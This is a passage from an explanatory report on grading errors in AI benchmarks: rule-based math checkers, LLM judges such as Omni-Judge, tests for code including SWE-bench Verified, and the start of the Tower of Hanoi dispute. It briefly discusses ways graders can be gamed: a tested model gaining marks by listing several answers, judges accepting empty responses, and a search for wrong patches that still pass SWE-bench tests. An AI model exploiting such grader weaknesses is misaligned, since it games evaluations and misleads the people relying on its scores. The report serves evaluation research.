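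Each percentage in the range from 53.8% to 95.2% leaves out the rewrites that its checker wasn't designed for, although Xin describes the range as a difference on identical inputs. For example, the string comparison rejected every unreduced fraction and every rewritten set, but its 95.2% doesn't include these failures. When all the rewrites count, the string comparison no longer leads the cascade, and the gap between the best and worst checkers grows to about 46 points.

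Excluding the generated answers also changes the order of the top methods. The cascade then accepts 88.3% of the rewrites it supports, the string comparison 87.8%, and the two Math-Verify configurations 84.1% and 57.5%.

The two Math-Verify configurations, which differ in one setting, disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. But Xin's counts imply that nearly half of these disagreements involved forms that the plain configuration doesn't support. Xin calls the LaTeX-only configuration the default, while Hugging Face describes the default as both kinds of extraction together and recommends that combination for model answers. The audit therefore doesn't show how the library performs with the recommended settings.

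### Which rewrites caused the failures

Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures. Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy strings, which are easy to fix, and not difficult mathematical notation. The rejection rates for each kind of rewrite give a different picture:

| Rewrite | Number of tests | Math-Verify, LaTeX | Math-Verify, plain | String comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
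| Spaces and punctuation | 15,704 | 37.2% | 50.0% | 4.4% |
| Fractions and decimals | 1,725 | under 1% | 19.1% | 25.4% |
| Unreduced fractions | 2,062 | 0.0% | 100%* | 100%* |
| Sets | 634 | 37.5% | 97.5%* | 100%* |

*\* The checker doesn't support this form. "Under 1%" follows from Xin's totals.*

The LaTeX configuration was as likely to reject an answer with a rewritten set as one with changed spacing or punctuation. Spacing and punctuation changes account for the largest share of its failures because they made up half of all the tests.

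It is still odd that these rewrites failed so often, since Hugging Face says Math-Verify's parser cleans up spaces and dots. The result may depend on where the full stop was placed. Models usually put it after the dollar sign that closes a LaTeX formula, and a full stop inside the formula is harder to parse.

The audit also included differences that Xin treats as matters of convention rather than errors. The LaTeX configuration accepted every answer in scientific notation, while the plain configuration and the string comparison accepted none. Adding "The answer is" before a correct answer reduced acceptance to between 28.2% and 48.9% for these three checkers. Requiring a bare answer can be reasonable, but the extractor then has to remove any surrounding words.

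These percentages don't measure how often a benchmark rejects correct answers, because real models don't produce the 43 rewrites equally often. Xin doesn't estimate the effect on any model's score. A model that always ends with a whole number in a box might trigger almost none of these failures, while one that regularly adds a full stop could trigger the same failure on every problem.

### When the checker returns no verdict

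The cascade accepted every correct answer it could process. Its 12.7% loss came entirely from answers it could not process, including all the unreduced fractions and all the sets. The string comparison always returned a result but lost points by rejecting correct answers. The cascade therefore needs a better parser, while the string comparison needs better rules for equality.

Many grading programs hide this difference by marking an answer wrong when the checker crashes or times out. Under this rule, if 1,000 correct answers had the same mix of forms as Xin's rewrites, the cascade would mark 127 of them wrong without having compared them with the key.

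Counting crashes as rejections can also make a checker look better than it is. A checker that crashed on every wrong answer would have a false acceptance rate of zero without ever identifying an error. Xin therefore reports both the share of inputs that received a verdict and the accuracy of those verdicts.

The checker in *Catch It Where It Happens* has four outcomes: the two sides agree, they disagree, the program can't evaluate them, or it runs out of time. It is meant to correct a model's mistakes while the model is still writing, and it interrupts only when the sides disagree. A benchmark can use the same four outcomes and send undecided answers to a person or another checker. Some evaluators also recheck rejected answers. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026), a model judge reviews the answers that a SymPy-based check has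 marked wrong.

### How a tolerance can accept a wrong answer

Numerical comparison needs some tolerance, because a decimal such as 0.333333 never quite equals 1/3. The cascade in Xin's audit used a relative tolerance of 0.0001. If *a* is the model's answer and *r* the reference answer, the rule is

|*a* − *r*| / |*r*| ≤ 0.0001

If a rule accepts any answer whose relative error is at most 0.0001, it allows larger errors for larger reference answers. When the reference answer is 10,000, the wrong answer 10,001 passes because its relative error is 1/10,000, or exactly 0.0001. When the reference answer is 9,000, 9,001 fails because its relative error is 1/9,000, or about 0.00011. When the reference answer is a million, the rule accepts anything from 999,900 to 1,000,100.

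Xin tested this with 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 whose reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference answer was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected all 1,287 answers.

The cascade accepted 16.0% of these wrong answers overall, but the rate would vary by benchmark. AIME answers never exceed 999, so this error cannot occur there. On a benchmark with many large whole numbers, every off-by-one answer above the threshold would pass, and counting problems can easily produce such answers.

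An absolute tolerance, which allows the same difference whatever the size of the answer, has the opposite weakness. With a limit of 0.000001, the checker rejects 0.33333 for 1/3, although the relative rule would accept it. The checker also accepts 0 when the reference answer is 0.0000005.

Chandak and colleagues allowed a 1% tolerance in answer matching. That may suit a physics calculation, but it would let 101 pass for 100 in a counting problem. A better rule is to require whole numbers to match exactly and to set the tolerance for other answers by the precision the question calls for.

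### Error rates on real model answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on model-written answers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training datasets, and GPT-4o labelled each response correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people independently labelled 1,000 responses, including some to science questions, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

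The table gives the false rejection rates on responses from one strong reasoning model of the time, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Problems | Verl | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| DeepScaleR | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| ORZ-Math | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 65% | 42% | 53% |

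Averaged over the four mathematics collections, the checkers accepted between 86% and 93% of the correct responses. Verl's checker did worst, which is unsurprising because it mostly matches strings and doesn't parse LaTeX. One rejected answer was 45° where the key was π/4, the same angle in radians. In another, the model wrote out the formula for the number of ways to choose 4 items from *n*, where the key used the symbol.

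In the science results, even the best of the three checkers rejected 42% of the correct responses. A checker that works well on MATH therefore needs a separate test before use on questions with more varied answers.

On mathematics, each checker's precision, the share of accepted responses that were correct, was at least 99%. But high precision does not guarantee a low false acceptance rate, the share of wrong responses that a checker accepts. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are correct, and a checker accepts 792 of those along with 8 of the 100 wrong ones. Its precision is 99%, but its false acceptance rate is 8%.

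Huang and colleagues also found that Math-Verify wrongly rejected more responses from stronger models. They attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models solve, which have more complicated answers that the checker is more likely to get wrong. This would make the best models look closer to the rest than they are. The models in the study are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed, but newer models also solve harder problems.

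Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a similar result from a rule-based checker on MATH-500, with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives.

### What share of the rejections were wrong?

Xu and colleagues looked only at rejected responses. They had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each of the more than 250,000 mathematics problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified four times. Prime Verifier, a widely used checker, rejected 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer. Two language models rechecked these responses, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct.

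The paper's abstract describes this as over 38% of all the model's responses, but by the paper's own numbers it is 38.5% of the rejected ones. The false rejection rate must be much lower. Four attempts at each of 250,000 problems make about a million responses. If the checker correctly accepted every response it didn't reject, it wrongly rejected 87,000 of about 860,000 correct responses, or about 10%, which is in line with the rates Huang and colleagues measured. The true rate could be higher, because some of the responses it didn't reject may have had no boxed answer or been wrong.

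The "correct" labels look reliable. Xu and colleagues read 200 responses that both models had judged correct and found one mistake. They didn't run the same check for correct responses that the two models had missed. Some of the 87,000 also depend on disputed conventions such as rounding, so a stricter examiner would count fewer.

The most common cause was ordinary language in the key or the response. For example, the key might be "Any odd number of participants" and the model's answer "odd", or the key "1,3" and the answer "1 and 3". Formatting was the second most common cause and notation the third. Language was therefore a bigger problem in these real answers than the spaces and punctuation that dominated Xin's tests, although Xu and colleagues relied on a language model to sort the causes.

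### Regrading a leaderboard

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) shows how much a poor grader can distort a public ranking. The leaderboard scored open models on 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems. Its old grader looked for a fixed closing sentence, parsed the answer with SymPy and compared it with the answer key. It could not match 1/3 with 0.333333 or "k = 1" with 1, and it could not compare matrices or sets.

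Hugging Face replaced this grader with Math-Verify and rescored all 3,751 models. On average, each model got credit for 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 points, and the top 20 on this test changed substantially. Scores more than doubled for the Qwen models and almost tripled for the DeepSeek models.

Better comparison accounts for only part of the gains. The DeepSeek models usually put their answers in a box, and the old grader could not extract boxed answers, so most of their gain came from better extraction. The largest average gain, 8.27 points, was in algebra, and Hugging Face attributes it to better handling of sets and matrices. It didn't measure the effects of extraction and comparison separately.

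A higher score does not prove that a checker is more accurate, since accepting more wrong answers also raises scores. In Hugging Face's own comparison on MATH, the score was 8.02% with the checker from Harness, a popular evaluation program, 12.88% with Qwen's and 13.28% with Math-Verify. The gap between Harness and Qwen is large enough to suggest that Harness missed many correct answers. The 0.4-point gap between Qwen and Math-Verify could come from correct answers that Qwen's checker missed or from wrong ones that Math-Verify accepted. Finding out which would require reading the answers on which the two checkers disagreed.

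## Using a language model as the judge

Rule-based checkers fail mostly on answers in forms that nobody planned for. A model judge can read a sentence, a list or an unfamiliar formula and decide whether it agrees with the reference answer, and many newer benchmarks rely on one. In *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach. They show cases where symbolic comparison fails in two popular evaluation frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, and report that their judge does clearly better. In one case, also included in ScienceToStartup's web summary of the paper, two versions of a formula for a decaying electric current differ only in that one begins "I(t) =" and the other gives just the right-hand side. The symbolic program rejected the match, and the judge accepted it.

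Cases like this show that a judge can recognize correct answers that the rules miss, but measuring how often it accepts wrong answers requires a test that includes them.

### What the judge receives

A judge usually receives the problem, the response, the reference answer and instructions. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Omni-MATH*, gave GPT-4o all of these to grade answers to 4,428 competition problems. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) also supplies the answer extracted from the response. For olympiad science problems, the judge in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) receives only the model's answer and the reference answer, and it replies "YES" or "NO".

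A judge given only the final answer and the reference answer takes little compute to run and can't be swayed by persuasive working. But like a rule-based checker, it has no information about what form of answer the question required. A judge given the whole response has to find the final answer before grading it, so it can make extraction errors as well as grading errors.

*ODSA* (2026) describes judging as a simple task because the judge has the correct answer and doesn't need to solve the problem. Chandak and colleagues' tests partly support this, since DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the true verdicts far better when it had the reference answer. Comparing two numbers or two names is simple, but comparing two formulas can require a proof.

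### What the instructions have to settle

A language model judge needs a rule for rounding. The science prompt in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, which comes from the benchmark's official grader, tells the judge to accept equivalent expressions, other names for the same compound, answers that match once units are taken into account, and numbers that agree when rounded to one decimal place, such as 6.69 and 6.7. The rounding rule works for that example, but read literally, it would also allow 0.04 when the correct answer is 0.01, because both round to 0.0.

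*ODSA* has its judge ignore differences in formatting and notation but reject answers with different values. This rule doesn't specify whether 6.69 and 6.7 count as different values, so the judge may grade such pairs inconsistently.

Some responses give several answers. If the reference answer is 2 and the response ends "x = 2 or x = 3", a judge that looks for the reference answer anywhere in the response will accept it, while a judge that requires the same final answer will reject it. Unless the judge has instructions for such cases, the model being tested can gain marks by giving several answers.

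The judge may also be unsure. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) lets its judge return "correct", "wrong" or "uncertain", and gives credit only for "correct". A separate "uncertain" verdict is still useful because evaluators can use it to find the answers a person should read.

Finally, the instructions should state whether the reference answer is always right. Telling the judge that it is keeps the task simple, but any mistake in the reference answer then becomes a grading mistake.

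### Alone, after a checker or in a panel

The simplest design sends every response to one judge, as Gao and colleagues did. Another design runs a rule-based checker first, which *Self-Retrospection Distillation* does in two ways. In mathematics, the judge grades only the problems whose reference answer is a description that no program can match. In search tasks, the judge rechecks answers that failed an exact match. Only the search method lets the judge accept a correct answer that the program wrongly rejected.

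Using a language model to recheck only the answers that a rule-based checker rejected can raise a score but never lower it. This suits mathematics, where rule-based checkers seldom accept wrong answers. However, any wrong answer the model accepts inflates the score.

*Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* tested 15 models on 133 research-level problems, with and without mathematical software, for a total of 3,990 answers. It sent the rejected answers to three judges, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and took the majority verdict.

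| Outcome | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The symbolic checker accepted the answer | 1,564 | 39.2% |
| The checker rejected it and the panel accepted it | 747 | 18.7% |
| Both rejected it | 1,679 | 42.1% |

*The first and last counts follow from the published percentages.*

The panel accounted for 23% to 44% of the answers credited as correct, depending on the run. The study warns that small gaps between models are therefore fragile.

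The three judges agreed on 97.2% of answers and split two to one on the rest, about 68 answers. Using a single judge would therefore have changed about 23 verdicts on average, or 0.6% of all answers, at a third of the cost.

All three judges were also among the 15 models under test. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* goes further by having each model judge its own answers, and lists this as a limitation. Self-judging risks favouritism. It also gives every model a different grader, so a difference between two models' scores may come from how they grade.

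There is limited evidence on whether judges favour models from their own provider. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared several judges with experts on legal research tasks and found that each judge agreed least with the experts on models from its own provider. It concludes that judges aren't lenient towards their own family, but low agreement could result from too much leniency as well as too much strictness.

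### The judge of Humanity's Last Exam

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic subjects, about a quarter of them multiple choice. Scale AI uses the January 2025 version of OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, according to its leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). The judge picks out the final answer from each response, compares it with the key and returns its verdict as JSON. Scale AI cautions that other judges or prompts could give slightly different results on borderline matters such as precision, and it asks evaluators to state which judge and prompt they used.

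When Scale AI last updated the page, in August 2025, the judge was still that version of o3-mini. Other researchers have chosen their own judges. *ODSA* used DeepSeek V4 Flash at low reasoning effort to grade answers to 50 questions from a subset with audited keys, so one mistaken verdict moves a score by 2 points. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* also used a DeepSeek model, and one of its authors checked the judge by hand. The author set aside three answers as too ambiguous to label and agreed with the judge on 120 of the remaining 124, or 96.8%. With a sample of that size, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 92% to 99%.

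Keeping the same judge makes new scores comparable with old ones. But an old judge eventually grades models much stronger than itself, whose answers may take forms it can't easily compare with the answer key.

### Repairing Omni-MATH

Ballon and colleagues tested how an outdated judge model can affect a benchmark's results. They started with Omni-MATH and Omni-Judge, a low-cost model that Gao and colleagues had trained to grade it. Before comparing judges, they corrected faulty problems so that these would not be mistaken for grading errors.

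A mathematician with PhD-level training read the 4,428 problems twice, fixing broken notation and restoring missing text and figures. The repairs changed 647 problems (14.6%). Another 247 were tagged because they could not be graded fairly by checking for one exact answer.

| Tag | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 115 | The key says only that the required circle exists. GPT-5 answered "True" and gave a proof, and Omni-Judge rejected it. |
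| Image | 61 | The question asks for the perimeter of a figure that isn't there. GPT-5 asked for the figure, and Omni-Judge marked it wrong. |
| Estimation | 54 | GPT-5 estimated 143,498 where the exact count is 130,348. The contest's formula gives this 18.44 points out of 25, and Omni-Judge gave no credit. |
| Should delete | 25 | The question asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in none of the contest's own problems. GPT-5 answered 22, which is right. |

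*Some problems have more than one tag.*

GPT-5 had no way to work out the last answer without seeing the contest papers, so it may have met the answer in training.

A better judge doesn't solve these issues. GPT-5 correctly said that it lacked the necessary information for 28 of the 61 image problems. Omni-Judge marked 27 of those replies wrong, and the newer GPT-5 mini marked all 28 wrong. Both judges would have accepted a guess that matched the number in the answer key.

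### Two judges and two winners

Removing the tagged problems left 4,181. Ballon and colleagues gave these to five leading models of the time and had both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini grade every model's answers. The last two columns show the score Omni-Judge gave minus the score GPT-5 mini gave, in percentage points, on the easiest and hardest quarters of the problems.

| Model | GPT-5 mini as judge | Omni-Judge | Difference, easiest quarter | Difference, hardest quarter |
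|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | −2.5 | −6.7 |

Gemini ranks first with GPT-5 mini as judge, and Kimi ranks first with Omni-Judge. In both rankings, the top model's 95% confidence interval lies entirely above the runner-up's. Those intervals measure the uncertainty from the limited number of problems, so they don't show that changing the judge could change the result.

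The scores differ most on the hardest problems, although for GPT-5 the gap is equally large on the easiest ones, but in the opposite direction. Among subjects, calculus had the largest gaps, up to 11.7 points for DeepSeek.

It isn't clear why Omni-Judge was so much harsher on Gemini than on Kimi. One possible cause is that some solutions were too long for Omni-Judge's token limit, which Ballon and colleagues set at 4,096 for input and output combined.

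Switching the judge from Omni-Judge to OpenAI's GPT-5 mini raised GPT-5's score by 1.1 points and Gemini's by 6.5, so there was no obvious bias towards OpenAI's model.

### What the disagreements were about

The two judges gave opposite verdicts on 338 of GPT-5's answers, but most of these disagreements cancelled out, so its two scores differ by only 1.06 points, or about 44 answers. Omni-Judge must therefore have rejected roughly 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted roughly 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. If GPT-5 mini was right each time, Omni-Judge wrongly rejected about 5% of GPT-5's correct answers and wrongly accepted about 23% of its incorrect ones.

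Two mathematicians reviewed 100 of the 338 disagreements. Of these, 11 involved wrong or incomplete answer keys and 3 involved ambiguous problems. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest. Its most common error, in 75 cases, was misjudging whether two answers were equal.

Some of these were easy. Omni-Judge failed to see, for instance, that 1/2 + √93/6 equals (3 + √93)/6. The comparison between a long sum and a short expression, mentioned earlier, was much harder. The problem asks for the smallest possible value of a certain sum over all orderings of the numbers from 1 to *n*. The key gives the answer as another sum:

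min(*n*, 1) + min(*n* − 1, 3) + min(*n* − 2, 5) + … + min(1, 2*n* − 1)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. GPT-5's final answer was *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. For *n* = 4, the key gives 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and GPT-5's formula gives 20/3, which also rounds up to 7.

To show that they always agree, note that the first number in each pair falls by 1 from term to term while the second rises by 2. The second is smaller at the start, and the first is smaller later on. Suppose *n* = 3*m*:

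1. The first *m* terms are the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on, which add up to *m*².
2. The other 2*m* terms run from 2*m* down to 1, which add up to *m*(2*m* + 1).
3. The total is 3*m*² + *m*, and this equals *n*(*n* + 1)/3.

The other values of *n* work in much the same way. Rounding up matters only when *n* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3.

Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because it involved rounding up and the key didn't. GPT-5 mini accepted it after finding the key's sum, not yet simplified, in the response and checking the simplification. A judge that saw only the two final answers would have had to find the connection itself. A program comparing the two answers for the first hundred values of *n* would also have found no difference, but that would not have proved them equal.

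In another case, the better judge rejected a correct answer because it followed its instructions. The problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 correctly answered that infinitely many pairs work, namely all those for which *m*² + *n*² = 5(*mn* − 1).

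GPT-5 mini had instructions to treat the key as correct, so it rejected GPT-5's answer for including extra pairs. Omni-Judge accepted the answer for a bad reason, treating it as equivalent to the key because it included the key's four pairs.

Ballon and colleagues adapted GPT-5 mini's prompt from the one for Humanity's Last Exam, which also has some wrong answer keys. Letting the judge overrule the key would be risky, because it would then have to solve the problem, and judges do much worse at that. It seems safer to have the judge grade by the key and separately flag any answer that makes the key look doubtful. Ballon and colleagues recommend allowing verdicts other than right and wrong, and using several judges on contested answers.

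### How the older judge had looked so good

In a 2024 paper, Gao and colleagues trained Omni-Judge on GPT-4o's verdicts on about 17,600 responses. It agreed with GPT-4o on more than 90% of responses to problems outside its training set. On 100 responses that graduate students labelled by hand, GPT-4o matched the students' labels 98% of the time and Omni-Judge 86%.

Being right 86% of the time is compatible with being wrong in 96.4% of disagreements, because the 338 disagreements were only 8% of GPT-5's answers. Omni-Judge may have been no less accurate in 2026 than in 2024.

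In 2024, models' scores on Omni-MATH ranged from 14% to 61%, and a judge with a 10% error rate could still tell most of them apart. But the five models in the later test scored within 11 points of one another, so errors of a few points could reorder them, especially when the judge made more errors on some models than on others.

The earlier figures may also have overstated how well the judge could tell right responses from wrong ones, because most responses were wrong at the time. If 70 of the 100 labelled responses were wrong, a judge that rejected every response would have been right 70% of the time.

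False rejections also limit how high any model can score. If a judge rejects 5% of correct answers, a model that solves every problem scores 95%, and scores on the benchmark appear to have levelled off.

### Do judges accept too much?

In the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, model judges, unlike rule-based checkers, tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In one study, a judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong responses on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. By the score formula from the start of this report, that judge would shrink a true 10-point gap between two models to 5 points. The rule-based checker from the same study would shrink it to 9.

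The tendency is much weaker when the answers are simple. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam problems, compared a GPT-5 judge with an exact-matching program on problems whose answers are whole numbers. The two agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 responses. The judge was more lenient in 351 of the disagreements and stricter in 132. That split is far too uneven to be chance, although *KCSAT-ML* reports no systematic tendency. The effect is too small to matter for most scores, and some of the 351 may be correct answers that the program misread. The comparison leaves out the quarter of responses in which the program found no answer, and these may well be harder to judge.

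Some judges are too strict. On *Legal Research Bench*, the Claude and Gemini judges made more than three false rejections for every false acceptance. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts slightly more than GPT-5.4 did, but the benchmark uses GPT-5.4 because its errors were more evenly split between false rejections and false acceptances. A response passes only if it meets every item on a list, so one-sided errors on single items add up. In mathematics, Gupta and Joshi cite a scoring model that accepted 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

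Judges seem most lenient when they have no simple answer to compare against. *QEDBench* finds that many judges of written proofs are too generous. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong responses but 83% of a strong model's, presumably because the strong model's mistakes were more convincing.

Some judges even accept responses with no content, so it can help to test a judge on a few of these as well as on realistic wrong answers.

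### Errors that judges share

Using several judges helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that the judges always fail together. A panel of *k* judges then carries about as much information as this number of independent ones:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item in the whole test.

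*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less overlap in errors among ten open-weight judges, which together provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. Choosing judges from different model families, or varying their prompts, did not remove the shared errors. On one dataset, errors were more strongly correlated within families than between them, so mixing families may still help a little.

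Neither study had judges grade mathematical answers against an answer key. The judges in the first study labeled texts, and those in the second chose the better of two responses. The correlation could be lower in mathematics, or higher if certain notations confuse most models. At the first study's correlation, the three-judge panel in the SageMath evaluation would be worth 1.7 independent judges. The panel was nearly unanimous, perhaps because most of the comparisons were easy, but the judges could also have made the same mistakes.

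A person who reviewed only the answers the judges disagree on would miss the errors that all the judges share, so they should also read a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. Adding a rule-based checker may help more than adding another judge, because it fails for different reasons.

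## Input and output rules for programs and puzzles

When the answer is a program or a list of moves, the grader can run it and check the result. Any solution that works should pass, however the model wrote it. But the answer still has to be in a form the grader can run, and tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include.

### Reading, printing and returning

Programming contests usually require a program that reads its input as text and prints the result. Some benchmarks instead give the model the start of a function to complete. The test calls the function and checks the value it returns, so a function that prints the right answer instead of returning it fails.

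Suppose the task is to read a list of whole numbers and print the largest. Program A finds the largest number correctly but prints it in a sentence. Program B works like this:

```
best = 0
for x in numbers:
    if x > best:
        best = x
print(best)
```

It starts from 0 and switches to any larger number it meets, so it gives the wrong answer when every number is negative.

| Input | Expected output | Program A | Program B |
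|---|---|---|---|
| 4 7 2 | 7 | The largest number is 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | The largest number is 5 | 5 |
| −3 −8 | −3 | The largest number is −3 | 0 |

*Invented example.*

Using exact comparison and only the first two tests, the grader rejects A and accepts B. Adding the third test makes it reject B, but adding more tests can't make it accept A.

Contest problems often put many separate cases into one input, so a program that solves only the first case would fail even if its algorithm is correct. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), 439 of the 500 problems use this format.

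### Problems with several right outputs

If the task is to print two numbers from the list 1, 2, 3, 4 that add up to 5, then "1 4" and "2 3" are both right. *CodeContests+* (2025) explains that the stored output for such a problem is usually just one of the possible answers. Contest sites therefore use a special judge, a program written for that problem that checks whether an output meets the conditions. Here it would check that both numbers are in the list and add up to 5.

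Special judges have bugs too. *CodeHacker* (2026) prompts a language model to look for missing checks, which let invalid outputs through, and for overly rigid comparison with the stored output. In the example, a judge that checks only the sum would wrongly accept "0 5", and one that accepts only "1 4" would wrongly reject "2 3".

Some evaluators leave these problems out. The results in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, for example, don't cover tasks where the solver has to construct one of many valid objects. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) instead has language models write the special judges and then review them. On a sample of 700 problems, the review mostly added stricter validity checks and more sensible error tolerances, which reduced false acceptances.

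### How many wrong programs pass

HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises from 2021, are the classic examples of benchmarks with weak tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, which lowered models' scores by up to 28.9%. In another study, the original MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected. Only about half of those programs were wrong on inspection, so the extended tests also had errors. About 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong too.

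Professional contest tests are much better but still miss bugs. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, examined 20,375 programs that people had submitted to AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, and that its tests had accepted. For each of 106 problems, they worked as follows:

1. A coding agent, a language model that can write and run code, received the problem and one correct solution. It wrote new test inputs without access to the official tests or the programs under audit.
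2. Eight accepted solutions ran on each input, and their agreement set the expected output.
3. A separate program checked that each input obeyed the limits in the problem statement.
4. Any program that gave a different output became a suspect, and further checks removed false alarms.

These are the results for one agent, OpenAI's Codex:

| Step | Programs |
|---|---|
| Failed the agent's tests but showed no wrong output on the official ones | 746 |
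| Removed: too slow on the official tests when rerun | 10 |
| Removed: the failure could not be reproduced | 7 |
| Removed: a larger group of accepted programs outvoted the expected output | 125 |
| Removed: only a rounding difference | 15 |
| Confirmed wrong | 589 |

Of the 125 programs cleared by the larger vote, 123 were solutions to the same problem, so one bad set of expected outputs would have raised the final count by about a fifth.

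Five agents together found that 906 of the accepted programs, or 4.4% of the sample, were wrong. This is not the false acceptance rate, which would require a count of all wrong submissions. The audit left out problems that need a special judge. The official tests were still the stronger grader overall, since they caught 1,136 wrong programs that Codex's tests missed.

Xie and colleagues discarded another 1,094 suspect programs because every input they failed on broke the problem's rules. For example, an empty list could crash a correct program for finding the largest number, but the problem may guarantee that the list has at least one number. Tests with such inputs reject correct programs, and some widely used training datasets have included such tests.

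Experts can also write tests aimed at known mistakes. For *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, 67 competitive programmers wrote test cases to catch wrong solutions the team had collected, because automatically generated tests had missed some of them.

### The tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and has to change the code. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains, the grader then runs two groups of tests, neither of which is shown to the model. One group failed before the original human fix and should now pass, and the other checks that nothing else has broken.

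OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three people on each. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it. At least six engineers had each reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious defects in 59.4% of them:

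| Defect | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem with narrow tests, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working fix that gives the function a different name fails immediately. In one problem with wide tests, the original human change fixed three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the model covers only one.

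At least 59.4% of the 138 audited problems were flawed, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The Decoder reported the percentage as if it applied to the whole benchmark. The flaw rate in the other 362 problems is unknown but probably lower, because o3 could usually pass their tests.

If no model could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Passing such a problem depends partly on whether the model saw the real fix during training.

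The tests can also be too weak to catch wrong fixes. Gupta and Joshi describe an attack that searched for wrong changes that would still pass, and found one for 28.5% of the sampled problems. That figure doesn't measure how often a model trying to fix the bug would pass with a wrong change. Extra tests written by language models did not solve the problem, because 61.9% of them were defective and rejected even the original human fix.

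OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, mainly because it found fewer signs there that models had seen the answers. That doesn't show the tests are fairer. OpenAI also points to GDPval, in which trained reviewers grade each piece of work as a whole. A reviewer can accept a fix with an unexpected function name and judge things that tests miss, such as whether the project's maintainers would merge the change. Human review costs much more than running tests, and reviewers may disagree.

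### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which started a long argument about what a required output measures. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one.

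To move *n* disks, a player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the minimum is 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

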